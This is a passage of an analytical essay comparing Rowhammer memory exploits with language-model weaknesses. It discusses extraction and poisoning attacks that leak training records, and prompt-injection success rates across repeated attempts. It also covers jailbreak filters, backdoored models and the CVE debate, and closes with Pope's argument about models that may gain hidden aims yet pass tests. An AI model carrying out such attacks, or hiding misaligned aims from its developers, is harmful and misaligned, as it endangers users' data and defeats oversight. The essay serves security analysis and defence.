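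Most of the evidence here comes from controlled experiments. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes fine-tuning two small models on emails from the energy company Enron, with some phone numbers repeated more often than others. The researchers prompted the models with the words just before a number and counted only exact matches as successes. In *CTIGuardian* (2025), the models were trained on sensitive reports about cyberattacks, and the hypothetical attacker had a copy of those reports with the secret parts removed. Both designs assume that the attacker knows the text around the secret. A former employee who remembers the company's standard letters might know it, but a stranger usually would not. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that extracting fine-tuning data is feasible in several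 fields, and proposes a defence that reduces performance only slightly.

Al Mamun and colleagues studied an attacker who can add some of the training data, perhaps as one of several organisations training a model together. The attacker planted text that made the model leak a record the attacker had never seen, with a success rate of up to 100 percent for language models. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, stopped this attack, but the researchers then devised another that got past it. In the first attack, the attacker helped to create the leak rather than just finding an existing flaw.

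Each of these cases thus supports a different part of the argument from Rowhammer. The repeated-word failure was a true glitch that became an exploit, but the text it was shown to recover was public. Fine-tuning on private records creates a real boundary and a real target, but engineers already treat leaks from it as a privacy problem, so few people would call them reliability problems. An apparently harmless failure that made a model reveal confidential records would combine the two. Nothing in the design of a language model rules this out as long as some of its users are not allowed to read everything it was trained on.

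## Whether a flaw must be reproducible to be exploited

The objection holds that the hardware exploits also needed a fault the attacker could reproduce when it mattered. Language models often answer the same question differently, so a critic can argue that their flaws are too unpredictable to exploit. That argument is hard to assess because people use "reproducible" and "deterministic" for three different properties.

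A system is *deterministic* if the same input always gives the same result, as a pocket calculator does. *Repeatability* is the tendency of a flaw to recur under the same conditions. A flaw can be repeatable without recurring every time. For example, a memory cell might flip in nine tests out of ten, or a question might usually make a model invent the same package name. An attack has a *stable success rate* if it works in a predictable share of attempts, even if nobody can predict which ones.

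An attacker can do without some kinds of reproducibility. Someone who sends a fraudulent email to a million strangers doesn't know who will fall for it, and the same person might not fall for it twice. But if one recipient in ten thousand is fooled, the sender still has a hundred victims.

### Repeated tests of the same memory

Kim and colleagues measured how repeatable bit flips are. They ran ten rounds of the same two tests on each of three memory modules, one from each manufacturer. The number of errors in every round was within 0.25 percent of the module's average. Individual cells were less consistent. Of the cells that failed at least once, 73 to 78 percent failed in every round, while 3 to 5 percent failed in only one.

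The same hammering does not always flip the same memory cells, but most flips are repeatable. The group's figures imply that, on average, about 85 to 88 percent of the flips in a single round were in cells that failed in all ten rounds.

The cells behaved this consistently only while conditions stayed similar. Heating the modules by 20 °C changed the number of errors by about 10 percent at most, but the data in memory mattered far more. A cell can lose only a charge that it holds, so nearly every cell flipped in only one direction. The contents of nearby cells also had an effect. One module produced 20,770 errors when the rows alternated between all 0s and all 1s, but only 57 when every row held the same value. An attacker who wants to repeat a particular flip may therefore also have to recreate the data around it.

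Seaborn and Dullien relied on repeatability when they chose a bit flip in advance for their kernel exploit, but they did not need the memory cell to flip every time. If an attempt fails at any of three points in their procedure, the program can start again.

Seaborn and Dullien's Native Client exploit did not need repeatable flips, because it used the first helpful flip, whether or not that cell would flip again. They say only that repeatable flips are *sometimes* easier to exploit than random ones. The 2003 attack on a Java virtual machine also worked with random errors. The objection's second premise, that all its conditions were necessary, is therefore false if "reproducible" means that the same bit must flip twice. Both of the 2015 exploits did need many flips, and the attacker had to be able to survive failed attempts.

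Seaborn and Dullien, who used the pseudonym Halvar Flake, presented *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (Seaborn and Flake, 2015) at the Black Hat security conference in August 2015. In the abstract, they wrote that most people had continued to treat Rowhammer as a reliability issue even after Kim and colleagues warned about security. They thought this was because the defect's probabilistic character made an exploit seem impractical, and they answered that this character "can be effectively tamed". Their explanation is a guess about other people's reasoning, but if it is right, specialists once dismissed Rowhammer with the argument that critics now apply to language models.

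### A threshold that moves

Memory is more erratic than the 2014 tests suggested. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Read Disturbance*, measured how many times a program must open the neighbouring rows before the first bit in a row flips. They tested 160 DDR4 chips and four chips of HBM2, a stacked type of memory. They repeated the measurement 100,000 times on one row of each chip and 1,000 times on many other rows.

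The threshold changed unpredictably from one measurement to the next. The highest value for a row could be 3.5 times the lowest, and the lowest sometimes took many measurements to appear, in one case 94,467. For 22 percent of the rows, only one measurement in 1,000 produced the minimum. The threshold varied more in denser and more advanced chips.

The number of times a row's neighbours must be opened before one of its bits flips varies over time, and this variation is a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker. An attacker who can hammer well past the highest threshold gets the flip whatever the threshold is at that moment. Many defences refresh a row before its neighbours have been opened too often, so their designers have to know the lowest threshold. Olgun and colleagues estimate that measuring every row in a single bank 94,467 times would take about 29 days, and the tester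 would still not know whether the true minimum had turned up. Designers can add a safety margin, but this slows the system. With one leading defence, a margin of 10 percent slowed it by 5.9 percent, and a margin of 50 percent slowed it by 45 percent.

*ρHammer* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows how attackers can get a reliable result from unreliable steps. Older attacks had stopped working on recent Intel processors, partly because these processors reorder instructions to save time, while hammering must follow a precise order to get past the memory's built-in protection. Chen and colleagues switched to prefetch instructions, which request data before it is needed without making the processor wait. They then put instructions that do nothing between the prefetches to keep them roughly in order. On one machine, too few or too many of these fillers produced no bit flips, so the attacker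 had to tune the number first.

After tuning, the program searched memory for bit flips on two machines, one with an Alder Lake processor and one with the newer Raptor Lake. It found 892 flips in 38 seconds on Alder Lake, 61 of them exploitable, and 846 in 35 seconds on Raptor Lake, 43 of them exploitable. The group then ran the complete attack five times on each machine and gained control of a page table. The attack took an average of 3 minutes 8 seconds on Alder Lake, ranging from 54 seconds to 6 minutes 44 seconds, and an average of 51 seconds on Raptor Lake, ranging from 20 seconds to 1 minute 55 seconds. Nobody could have predicted how long a particular run would take, but the difference would have mattered little to the computer's owner.

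The attack produced no bit flips on one of the seven DDR4 modules with any processor, and it produced none on the newer DDR5 modules. A firmware setting called "Rowhammer Prevention" removed nearly all the flips.

### Why a model's answers vary

Sampling, the random choice of each token according to the model's probabilities, is the best-known reason a language model can answer the same prompt differently. A flaw is still predictable enough for an attacker to use, because the probabilities stay the same as long as the model and the prompt do. An answer with a 1 percent chance has that chance on every attempt.

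Operators can turn sampling off by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Answers to the same prompt still vary, which the passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes as surprising.

The passage comes from a study that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. A common explanation for the variation had been that graphics processors do many calculations at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's reply that a model's normal operation usually contains no additions whose result depends on this order. The lab traced most of the variation to how busy the server is.

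Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on demand. The batch size affects how the software divides long sums into blocks, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. Order matters because computers round as they go. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a rounding difference like this can change which of two almost tied tokens is chosen. Since each token influences the next, the rest of the answer may then change too.

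Strictly speaking, the server is deterministic, but its input includes the batch size, which the user can neither see nor choose. Other customers' requests can therefore change what a user reads, similar to the way one program can disturb another's row of memory. To exploit this, a customer would have to know which near-tie between tokens the extra traffic would tip, and in whose conversation.

Engineers can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines responsible to add numbers in the same way whatever the batch size. SGLang, a program for running language models, has adopted the approach. Morph, which sells AI tools for editing code, reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without the fix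 and only one with it. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 percent, which helps explain why an operator might not use it.

A model doesn't have to be deterministic for an attacker to exploit it. Those 80 outputs differed somewhere in their wording, but all of them could have contained the same mistake. An attacker who wants a model to name a certain package doesn't care how the rest of the sentence is worded.

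A more serious obstacle for attackers is that developers change the system without telling its users. They may replace the model, adjust its filters or rewrite its system prompt. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts for two successive versions of an Anthropic model and calls model quirks a moving target. Only one of the prompts forbids bullet points in reports unless the reader asks for them. An attack that relied on the layout of the model's answers could stop working when the version changed.

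An attacker who perfects a prompt on one model may have it answered by another, because the model named in a request is not always the one that responds. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer queries on some sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The share can be much higher in particular kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100 percent on one test, ProgramBench, and adds that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

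### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attacker makes *n* attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1 percent and *n* = 300, this is about 95 percent, so at one attempt a minute the attack would probably succeed within five hours. The same formula is used in the measure of memorized text that counts how often a passage appears in many tries.

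The kernel exploit also fits quite well a model in which each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so that the average number of attempts is 1/*p*. On Brasser and colleagues' three undefended computers, the exploit needed an average of 11, 42 and 53 attempts, which means that each attempt succeeded about 9, 2.4 and 1.9 percent of the time. These rates would be very poor for ordinary software, but the exploit still took over all three machines.

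Kim and colleagues used the same arithmetic against the attacker in a defence called PARA. Each time a row closes, the memory controller has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of refreshing one of its two neighbours, chosen at random. A given neighbour therefore has a 99.95 percent chance of not being refreshed. If a flip takes 100,000 openings, the attacker needs that many in a row without a refresh of the target row, and even a year of constant hammering would succeed with a probability of only about 1 in 10 trillion. Because PARA refreshes rows at random, it needs no record of which rows are under attack. But if 50,000 openings are enough to flip a bit, the yearly probability rises to 0.7 percent, so the unstable thresholds that Olgun and colleagues found are a problem for this defence.

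The formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. PARA's designers could guarantee this by making a fresh random choice each time. Attackers have no such guarantee. If their method never works on a particular target, all 300 attempts will fail. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, does better than the formula predicts.

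The victim may also notice. Let each failed attempt end the attack with probability *d*, perhaps because the computer crashes or somebody closes the attacker's account, and let *S* be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it fails without consequences, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance *S*. So

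*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*,

and solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 1 percent and *d* = 5 percent, the attacker succeeds about 17 percent of the time, even with no limit on the number of attempts, because the attack lasts about 17 attempts on average, each with a 1 percent chance of success. If *d* is also 1 percent, the attacker succeeds about half the time. If failures carry no risk, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

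Whether an unreliable flaw can be exploited therefore depends on how the chance that an attempt succeeds, *p*, compares with the chance that it is detected, *d*. When a program hammers memory and fails, its markers are usually all still in place and the machine's owner sees nothing, although a stray flip may crash something. Each failed attack on a mail assistant leaves a message in the victim's inbox, where the victim may read it.

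### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Some developers now test how often prompt injection works after one attempt and after many, and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Most of the figures are for Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operates a computer through the graphical interface and when it writes code in a restricted environment. A later VentureBeat article reports how Opus 4.8 fared against a program that adapts its attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 on a general test by Gray Swan.

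| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
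| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, safeguards on | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | General test | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ too much to compare most of the rows. For instance, Opus 4.8 did worse at coding than Opus 4.6, but this may be because it faced a more capable attacker rather than because it is a weaker model.

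The three figures for Opus 4.5 come from one benchmark, and they show how far the attempts behave as if they were independent. If they were independent and each had the same 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38 percent of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99 percent of the time. The actual figure is a little lower for ten attempts and much lower for a hundred. The most likely reason is that 4.7 percent is an average over easy and hard cases. If each attempt worked 9.4 percent of the time in half of the cases and never in the other half, the average would still be 4.7 percent, but ten attempts would succeed about 31 percent of the time and a hundred about 50 percent. Repeated attempts therefore raise the success rate only until the attacker has broken every case that can be broken.

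Opus 4.6 fits the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would be 99 percent sure of succeeding within 24 attempts, but more than a fifth of the attacks on the graphical interface had still failed after 200. Applying the simple formula to models therefore tends to overestimate how much repeated attempts help, sometimes by a lot. But a rise from 4.7 to 63 percent is still very large, and a company that knew only the first figure would have badly underestimated its risk.

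Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, describes its results as similar or better on every prompt injection test reported. The improvement varies with how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model seldom gave way to attacks typed directly into the chat, but did so more often when they came through tools and outside content.

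A run of 129 failed attacks does not establish a success rate of zero. If attacks worked in 2.3 percent of scenarios, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successful attacks about one time in twenty. The scenarios would also have to resemble what real attackers will try for the result to apply to them, and attackers will look for scenarios that the testers left out.

### When chance protects the target

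The reproducibility condition still applies, but in a weaker form. An attacker needs to be able to make enough attempts without spending too much time or money, and to recognise a success, but does not need the model to be deterministic or even to find the same weak spot twice. Whether a model's variability protects against an attack depends on these conditions, which differ between attacks.

A dishonest supplier may hope that an agent paying invoices will misread a figure in the supplier's favour. If the agent does so at random, once in a hundred invoices, the supplier has little to gain. The supplier may send only one invoice a month, and could lose the contract if a clerk questions a strange layout. Here *d* is much larger than *p*, and the critic is right that an unreliable quirk is close to useless.

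The supplier can improve its chances by practicing. If the customer uses a model that anyone can buy access to, the supplier can test thousands of invented invoices on it in private, then send the layout that the model misreads most often. Failures during these tests do the supplier almost no harm. This is the same strategy as templating, and it requires repeatability, because the layout has to work on the customer's agent as it did in the tests.

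An attacker's practice loses its value if the system changes before the attack. A memory chip stays in its computer for years, and its weak cells mostly stay weak. A developer can replace a hosted model overnight, and OpenAI's filter stopped Dropbox's repeated-token prompts five days after Dropbox reported them. Such changes can also disable a prompt that works for an attacker, even if no one else knew about it. But an update does not necessarily remove a weakness. Invented package names, for example, persisted from 2024 to 2026. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may also leave it unchanged for as long as it would keep a memory chip.

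Feedback matters because the formula includes successes that the attacker cannot recognise. Suppose someone asks a model 300 times for a confidential figure, and each answer has a 1 percent chance of being correct. There is a 95 percent chance that the true figure appears at least once, but nearly all of the answers will be false. As with memorized secrets, the answers are useful only if the attacker has some way to check them. An attacker who gets a mail assistant to send out documents can tell that the attack worked when the documents arrive.

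Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If the test resembles real conditions, the 2 percent success rate measured for Opus 5 means that an attacker who makes 15 attempts against each of 10,000 users can expect to succeed against about 200 of them. This expected number is the same even if the outcomes for different users are correlated. Each user faces little risk, and the attacker doesn't have to fail repeatedly in front of the same person.

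A model's flaw can be more useful to an attacker than a bit flip because it is often easier to reproduce on other targets. Weak cells differ from one memory module to the next, so a Rowhammer attacker has to search for them on each new machine. Customers of a hosted model usually share the same weights, so a prompt that works on one account will often work on others. The nested-fiction jailbreak also worked on models from different companies.

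## Whether a model quirk is a fault, and whether it can be repaired

Critics of the Rowhammer comparison can also argue that a model quirk is not a fault, so there is nothing to repair. When Rowhammer flips a bit, the memory chip has failed to preserve the data it stores. But when a language model outputs the name of a package that doesn't exist, the computer has normally done every calculation correctly, and the weights made that output likely.

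### What counts as a fault

A fault is a departure from specified behaviour. For a long time, the rule that reading memory should not change it was just an assumption on which all software was written. Since about 2014, memory makers have been able to state how many times a computer can open a row before bits in the neighbouring rows may flip. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) describes this entry, the *maximum activate count*, which is stored in a small read-only chip on the memory module. It can be a number, such as 300,000, or "untested", or "unlimited", which means the maker claims the module is free of Rowhammer.

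For most of the 42 DDR4 modules that Frigo and colleagues examined, the maker listed the number of times a row can be opened as "unlimited". If hammering, which means opening a row repeatedly, flips a bit in one of these modules, the maker's claim is false. If the listed number is 300,000 and a bit flips after 400,000 openings, the claim still holds, because the maker left it to the rest of the computer to stay below the limit. An attacker could use either flip, but only the one in the "unlimited" module is a fault.

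The only exact specification for a language model is that the computer must multiply and add the right numbers. By that standard, GPUHammer caused faults because it changed the weights the developer had stored in memory, but an invented package name is not a fault. A missing security check in ordinary software is not a fault by that standard either, because the processor still carries out the program's instructions exactly as written. Programmers call it a bug because they compare the code with what its developers wanted it to do, and a model can be compared with its developers' intentions in the same way.

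### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

Security specialists give known flaws identifiers from a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. EchoLeak has one. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that when US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE identifier for every entry.

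NVIDIA's AI Red Team makes the fullest argument for keeping model quirks out of the CVE catalogue in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. The team points out that many proposed CVEs for models describe flaws in the software that loads or serves the model, and that some concern tampering before the model reaches its user. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorization or a tendency to misread doctored images, which NVIDIA does not consider a vulnerability in the model.

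NVIDIA compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a website and works out the contents of its database one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website that let the attacker query it. Similarly, a model that reproduces memorized text or follows a jailbreak prompt is performing ordinary inference, computing outputs from inputs. The application around it has failed to control access, detect suspicious queries or filter the answers.

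NVIDIA also doubts that CVE identifiers for models would be useful. Anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try these attacks, so an entry for one model would only repeat what is true of all of them. CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but users have no specific flaw to look for or patch to install when the problem is a statistical tendency.

The one exception is a model with a hidden trigger, which an attacker can create by planting malicious examples in the training data. An image classifier, for instance, might then mislabel any picture containing a certain mark. The flaw is in a specific file of weights, which users can identify and stop using. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE, but thinks checking where models and data come from is often a better remedy.

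### Where the case holds and where it fails

The exception, a poisoned model, complicates the claim that models perform inference as designed. It also computes exactly what its weights determine, so it has no fault if "as designed" refers to that computation. But if the phrase refers to what the developer wanted, a mail assistant that obeys a stranger isn't working as designed either.

A design can itself be a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues use CERT/CC's definition, which covers defects, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. They repeat co-author Allen Householder's argument that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes existed. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a problem for image classifiers only when cars began to drive themselves.

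NVIDIA is right that the harm usually happens in the surrounding software, but this was also true of Rowhammer. A memory maker could have argued in 2015 that Linux was to blame for keeping page tables next to ordinary programs' data. Brasser and colleagues stopped the exploit by changing only the kernel, but the chips were still faulty, because programmers everywhere relied on memory to keep its contents.

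The comparison with SQL depends on a website being able to query a database safely. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, apply this test when one product is vulnerable because it uses another's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that fails to do so gets its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all.

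Whether an application can use a model securely depends on the task. A developer can protect a mail assistant from strangers' instructions by giving it no more permissions than the strangers have, even though the model itself can't reliably tell instructions from data. If the assistant lacks that limit, the flaw is in the application, as NVIDIA would expect. But limiting permissions doesn't help a website that relies on a classifier to keep out forbidden pictures, because the attacker only needs the classifier to give the wrong answer.

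CERT/CC published a note about this second problem in 2020. It concerns neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. CERT/CC states that an attacker can change an input slightly and get a completely different label from the network. In one demonstration on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and covered every affected system in one note, without listing any vendors.

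A weakness can be a fault even if all models share it. The MD5 algorithm, once widely used to verify files, has a CVE identifier for a weakness that affects every program relying on it. Rowhammer likewise affected memory from all three manufacturers in Kim and colleagues' study.

Spring and colleagues, some of whom had also written CERT/CC's note, applied the CVE rules of the time and concluded that gradient descent qualified for an identifier, but they found reasons to doubt that assigning one would work well. Its standard severity score came out at the maximum of 10 because the reasonable worst case included a car crash. They did not consider this a sensible score for an algorithm with so many uses. Several of them, and several CERT/CC analysts, thought the problem belonged in a catalogue of general weaknesses, partly because gradient descent has no owner who could be asked to fix it.

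That is close to NVIDIA's position, and prompt injection shows its practical advantage. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a CVE record for GitLab, a code management service. The record describes a flaw that could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion of a bug or task). It lists the affected versions, including those from 17.8 to just before 17.8.2, so an administrator knows what to install. A record stating that language models may follow instructions in other people's text would be accurate but much less useful to the administrator.

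The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign vulnerability identifiers to do so whether or not a fix is available. Spring and colleagues foresaw that owners might learn exactly which of their systems were vulnerable but have no fix to install. They thought the warning could still lead owners to protect those systems better or reconsider whether they needed them.

A model sometimes does have a discrete defect. CSET's *Securing AI* observes that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a model, so there is usually no faulty line of code. But Yona and colleagues found and corrected the cause of the repeated-word failure in open models. If researchers become better at this kind of work, NVIDIA's argument about fixable weaknesses will apply to fewer quirks.

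### What the official bodies have decided

The CVE Program has moved some way towards NVIDIA's view without adopting it. In October 2025 its working group on AI presented a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This leaves room for flaws in the models, as do the current rules, which forbid deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the grounds that a product involves AI or machine learning. Under these rules, if the organisation responsible cannot reach a clear decision, it should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the issue under a common name.

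CERT/CC is more willing to handle flaws in models. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw and have the report sent to CERT/CC, among others. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the university's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, said CERT/CC could issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for such flaws. People who find a problem in one model often report it only to that model's vendor, and nobody checks whether other vendors' models have the same weakness.

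NVIDIA sees little value in recording a weakness that every model has, but by McIlvenny's reasoning, this is when a common record is most useful to a coordinator, because dozens of companies may need the same warning. Both can be right, since a single note to all vendors is different from a separate CVE for each model. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a middle way, a disclosure process designed for machine learning and separate from the one for security vulnerabilities.

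This dispute is mainly about how to keep a useful catalogue. Even if NVIDIA wins it completely, an attacker can still exploit a model's behaviour through an application, just as attackers exploited weak memory cells through Linux.

### A behaviour policy as a specification

Several developers publish documents about how their models should behave, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Such a policy could supply the missing standard, because the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The Program also advises that if a supplier considers something a vulnerability in its product, others should agree.

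If a developer had a policy promising accurate answers, many quirks, such as miscounting the letters in a word, would be faults. They still wouldn't be vulnerabilities, because the CVE Program also expects a security impact, such as more access for an attacker. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Under the program's rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method is not normally a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Bypassing a learned refusal seems to fit that exclusion, as does getting a new virus past a virus scanner. Eurostar's filter, however, had a specific flaw, because the server checked only the latest message.

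Policies for model behavior are also hard to word precisely. A tester can count how many times a memory row opened before a bit flipped, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was helpful or a refusal excessive. Spring and colleagues suggest a more measurable policy for classifiers, an acceptable error rate, but warn that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about.

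Suppose the developer of a malware detector promises that it will miss no more than one malicious file in 1,000. A single missed file does not break this promise. But an attacker who learns how to evade the detector can get every file through. Whether the detector has met its specification then depends on whether the promise covered only ordinary files or also files an attacker chooses.

Memory makers who declare an unlimited activate count make a promise that covers every pattern of reads, including patterns an attacker designs. The error rates that developers publish for models are averages over a set of test inputs. A behaviour policy can serve as a specification, and may be a good one for a narrow task with measurable results, but it would be comparable to the memory makers' promise only if the developer was prepared to apply it to the worst input anyone could find.

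### How memory makers tried to repair Rowhammer

Computer makers first responded to Rowhammer by refreshing memory twice as often. This used more energy and delayed other work, and researchers showed that it did not stop attacks. Refreshing only the rows in danger uses less energy and causes less delay. Intel built this into the memory controllers of some server processors, which refreshed a row's neighbours once the row had been opened more times than the module's maximum activate count. If the module's entry for that count was "untested", the controller doubled the refresh rate instead. Frigo and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting the entry on one module and timing its reads, where they found twice as many pauses for refreshes.

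Memory makers later built a defence of this kind, called *target row refresh* (TRR), into DDR4 chips. TRR is meant to detect which rows a program is hammering and refresh the neighbouring rows an extra time before they lose too much charge. The makers advertised the new memory as free of Rowhammer but did not disclose how the defence worked. The standard attacks flipped no bits on any of the 42 modules tested, so the claim at first seemed justified.

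Frigo and colleagues then attached modules to a programmable controller that let them choose each command the chips received. They observed when bits flipped and worked out from this how the chips tracked hammered rows. They found that TRR was a name for several different mechanisms, most of which failed when a program hammered many rows instead of one or two. The group wrote a program, also called TRRespass, that searches for effective patterns without knowledge of the chip's design. It flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules, including some from each of the three main manufacturers, and on 5 of 13 phones. Some modules required a pattern of as many as 19 rows.

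The other 29 modules may have had better protection, or TRRespass may not have found the right pattern. The underlying defect had meanwhile worsened. With TRR disabled, bits in some newer chips flipped after only 45,000 openings, about a third as many as the most sensitive module in the 2014 study needed.

Later work suggests that memory makers have still not solved the problem. In 2025, Chen and colleagues got past TRR on all but one of their newly bought DDR4 modules, though they acknowledge that attacks are getting harder on newer machines. The motherboard maker MSI released a fix after the researchers reported their results. The attacks on SK Hynix's DDR5 chips and on graphics cards with error correction show that newer kinds of memory are vulnerable too.

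### How developers try to repair a model

Spring and colleagues distinguish a *fix*, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a *mitigation*, which makes a flaw less harmful but leaves it in place. TRR is a mitigation, because the weak cells remain and the chip is designed to refresh them in time. Engineers therefore sometimes only mitigate hardware flaws too, so the ability to fix flaws does not distinguish hardware from models.

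The usual repairs for models are mitigations too. Retraining a model on examples of the attack makes the unwanted answer less probable. CERT/CC said in its 2020 note that this was the only well-tested defence for classifiers that must face attackers, and that it made attacks significantly harder but did not guarantee protection. Other defences alter the input before the model receives it, or hide the information that attackers use to design their inputs. These fail once the attacker knows about them, and the Rowhammer defence TRR had also owed some of its apparent success to secrecy.

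A filter can block one form of an attack and miss another, just as TRR stopped the familiar hammering patterns but missed those with many rows. Dropbox, for example, got around OpenAI's block on repeated tokens. After the 2025 report on jailbreaks that worked across many companies' services, vendors changed those services to prevent the jailbreaks, according to CERT/CC. Such changes can stop the reported wording while another wording still works.

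Hardware engineers know what they have to prevent, which is an important advantage. A bit flips only if neighbouring rows open too many times between refreshes, so a defence that always refreshes its row before then will work. PARA refreshes rows at random, but its designers could still calculate how often it would fail. The number of openings needed to flip a bit varies, but a safety margin can allow for that.

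Nobody has found a comparable quantity for prompt injection or invented package names. A developer who retrains a model can measure how often the behaviour occurs on test prompts, but cannot yet identify a limit below which it will never occur. Retraining may also change other answers, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. The developer therefore has to test those answers again.

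Developers can at least deliver a repair faster than memory makers, as long as they host the model themselves.

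## Who the attacker is when the concern is a model's own values

A thief who plants instructions in an email and a person who hammers memory to take over a server both want something from the victim. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, worry instead that training may leave a model with aims of its own, or with a habit of doing whatever scores well. They also worry that developers won't notice because the model behaves well in tests.

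People often use the history of computer security to argue that finding no flaws in a model does not show it to be safe. DDR4 memory is a good precedent because it withstood the standard Rowhammer attacks, and researchers kept searching until they found better ones. But when the concern is a model's values, it is less clear who is searching, and the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that nobody is.

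### Pope's argument

Pope was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Yudkowsky recommends a *security mindset*, which means assuming a design is broken until it survives determined attempts to break it. Pope, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent, replied that security is a poor model for this part of alignment.

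1. Security defences fail over time because intelligent attackers look for what they miss. If a defence blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will switch to the other 1 percent, and it will soon block almost none.
2. Training a model to have good values faces no such opponent. The training process follows fixed mathematical rules, which do not change to defeat a method that developers have found.
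3. A method that gives models good values 99 percent of the time will therefore go on doing so.
4. Such a method is close to a full solution, because developers can deal with most of the remaining failures.

The 99 percent is the share of training runs that produce a model with good values, not a share of a model's answers. To handle the other 1 percent, Pope suggested training several models and having them check one another. If three models each had an independent 1 percent chance of turning out badly, at least two would turn out badly only about 3 times in 10,000. But models trained on the same data and scored the same way may well fail together, and then the chance is closer to 1 in 100.

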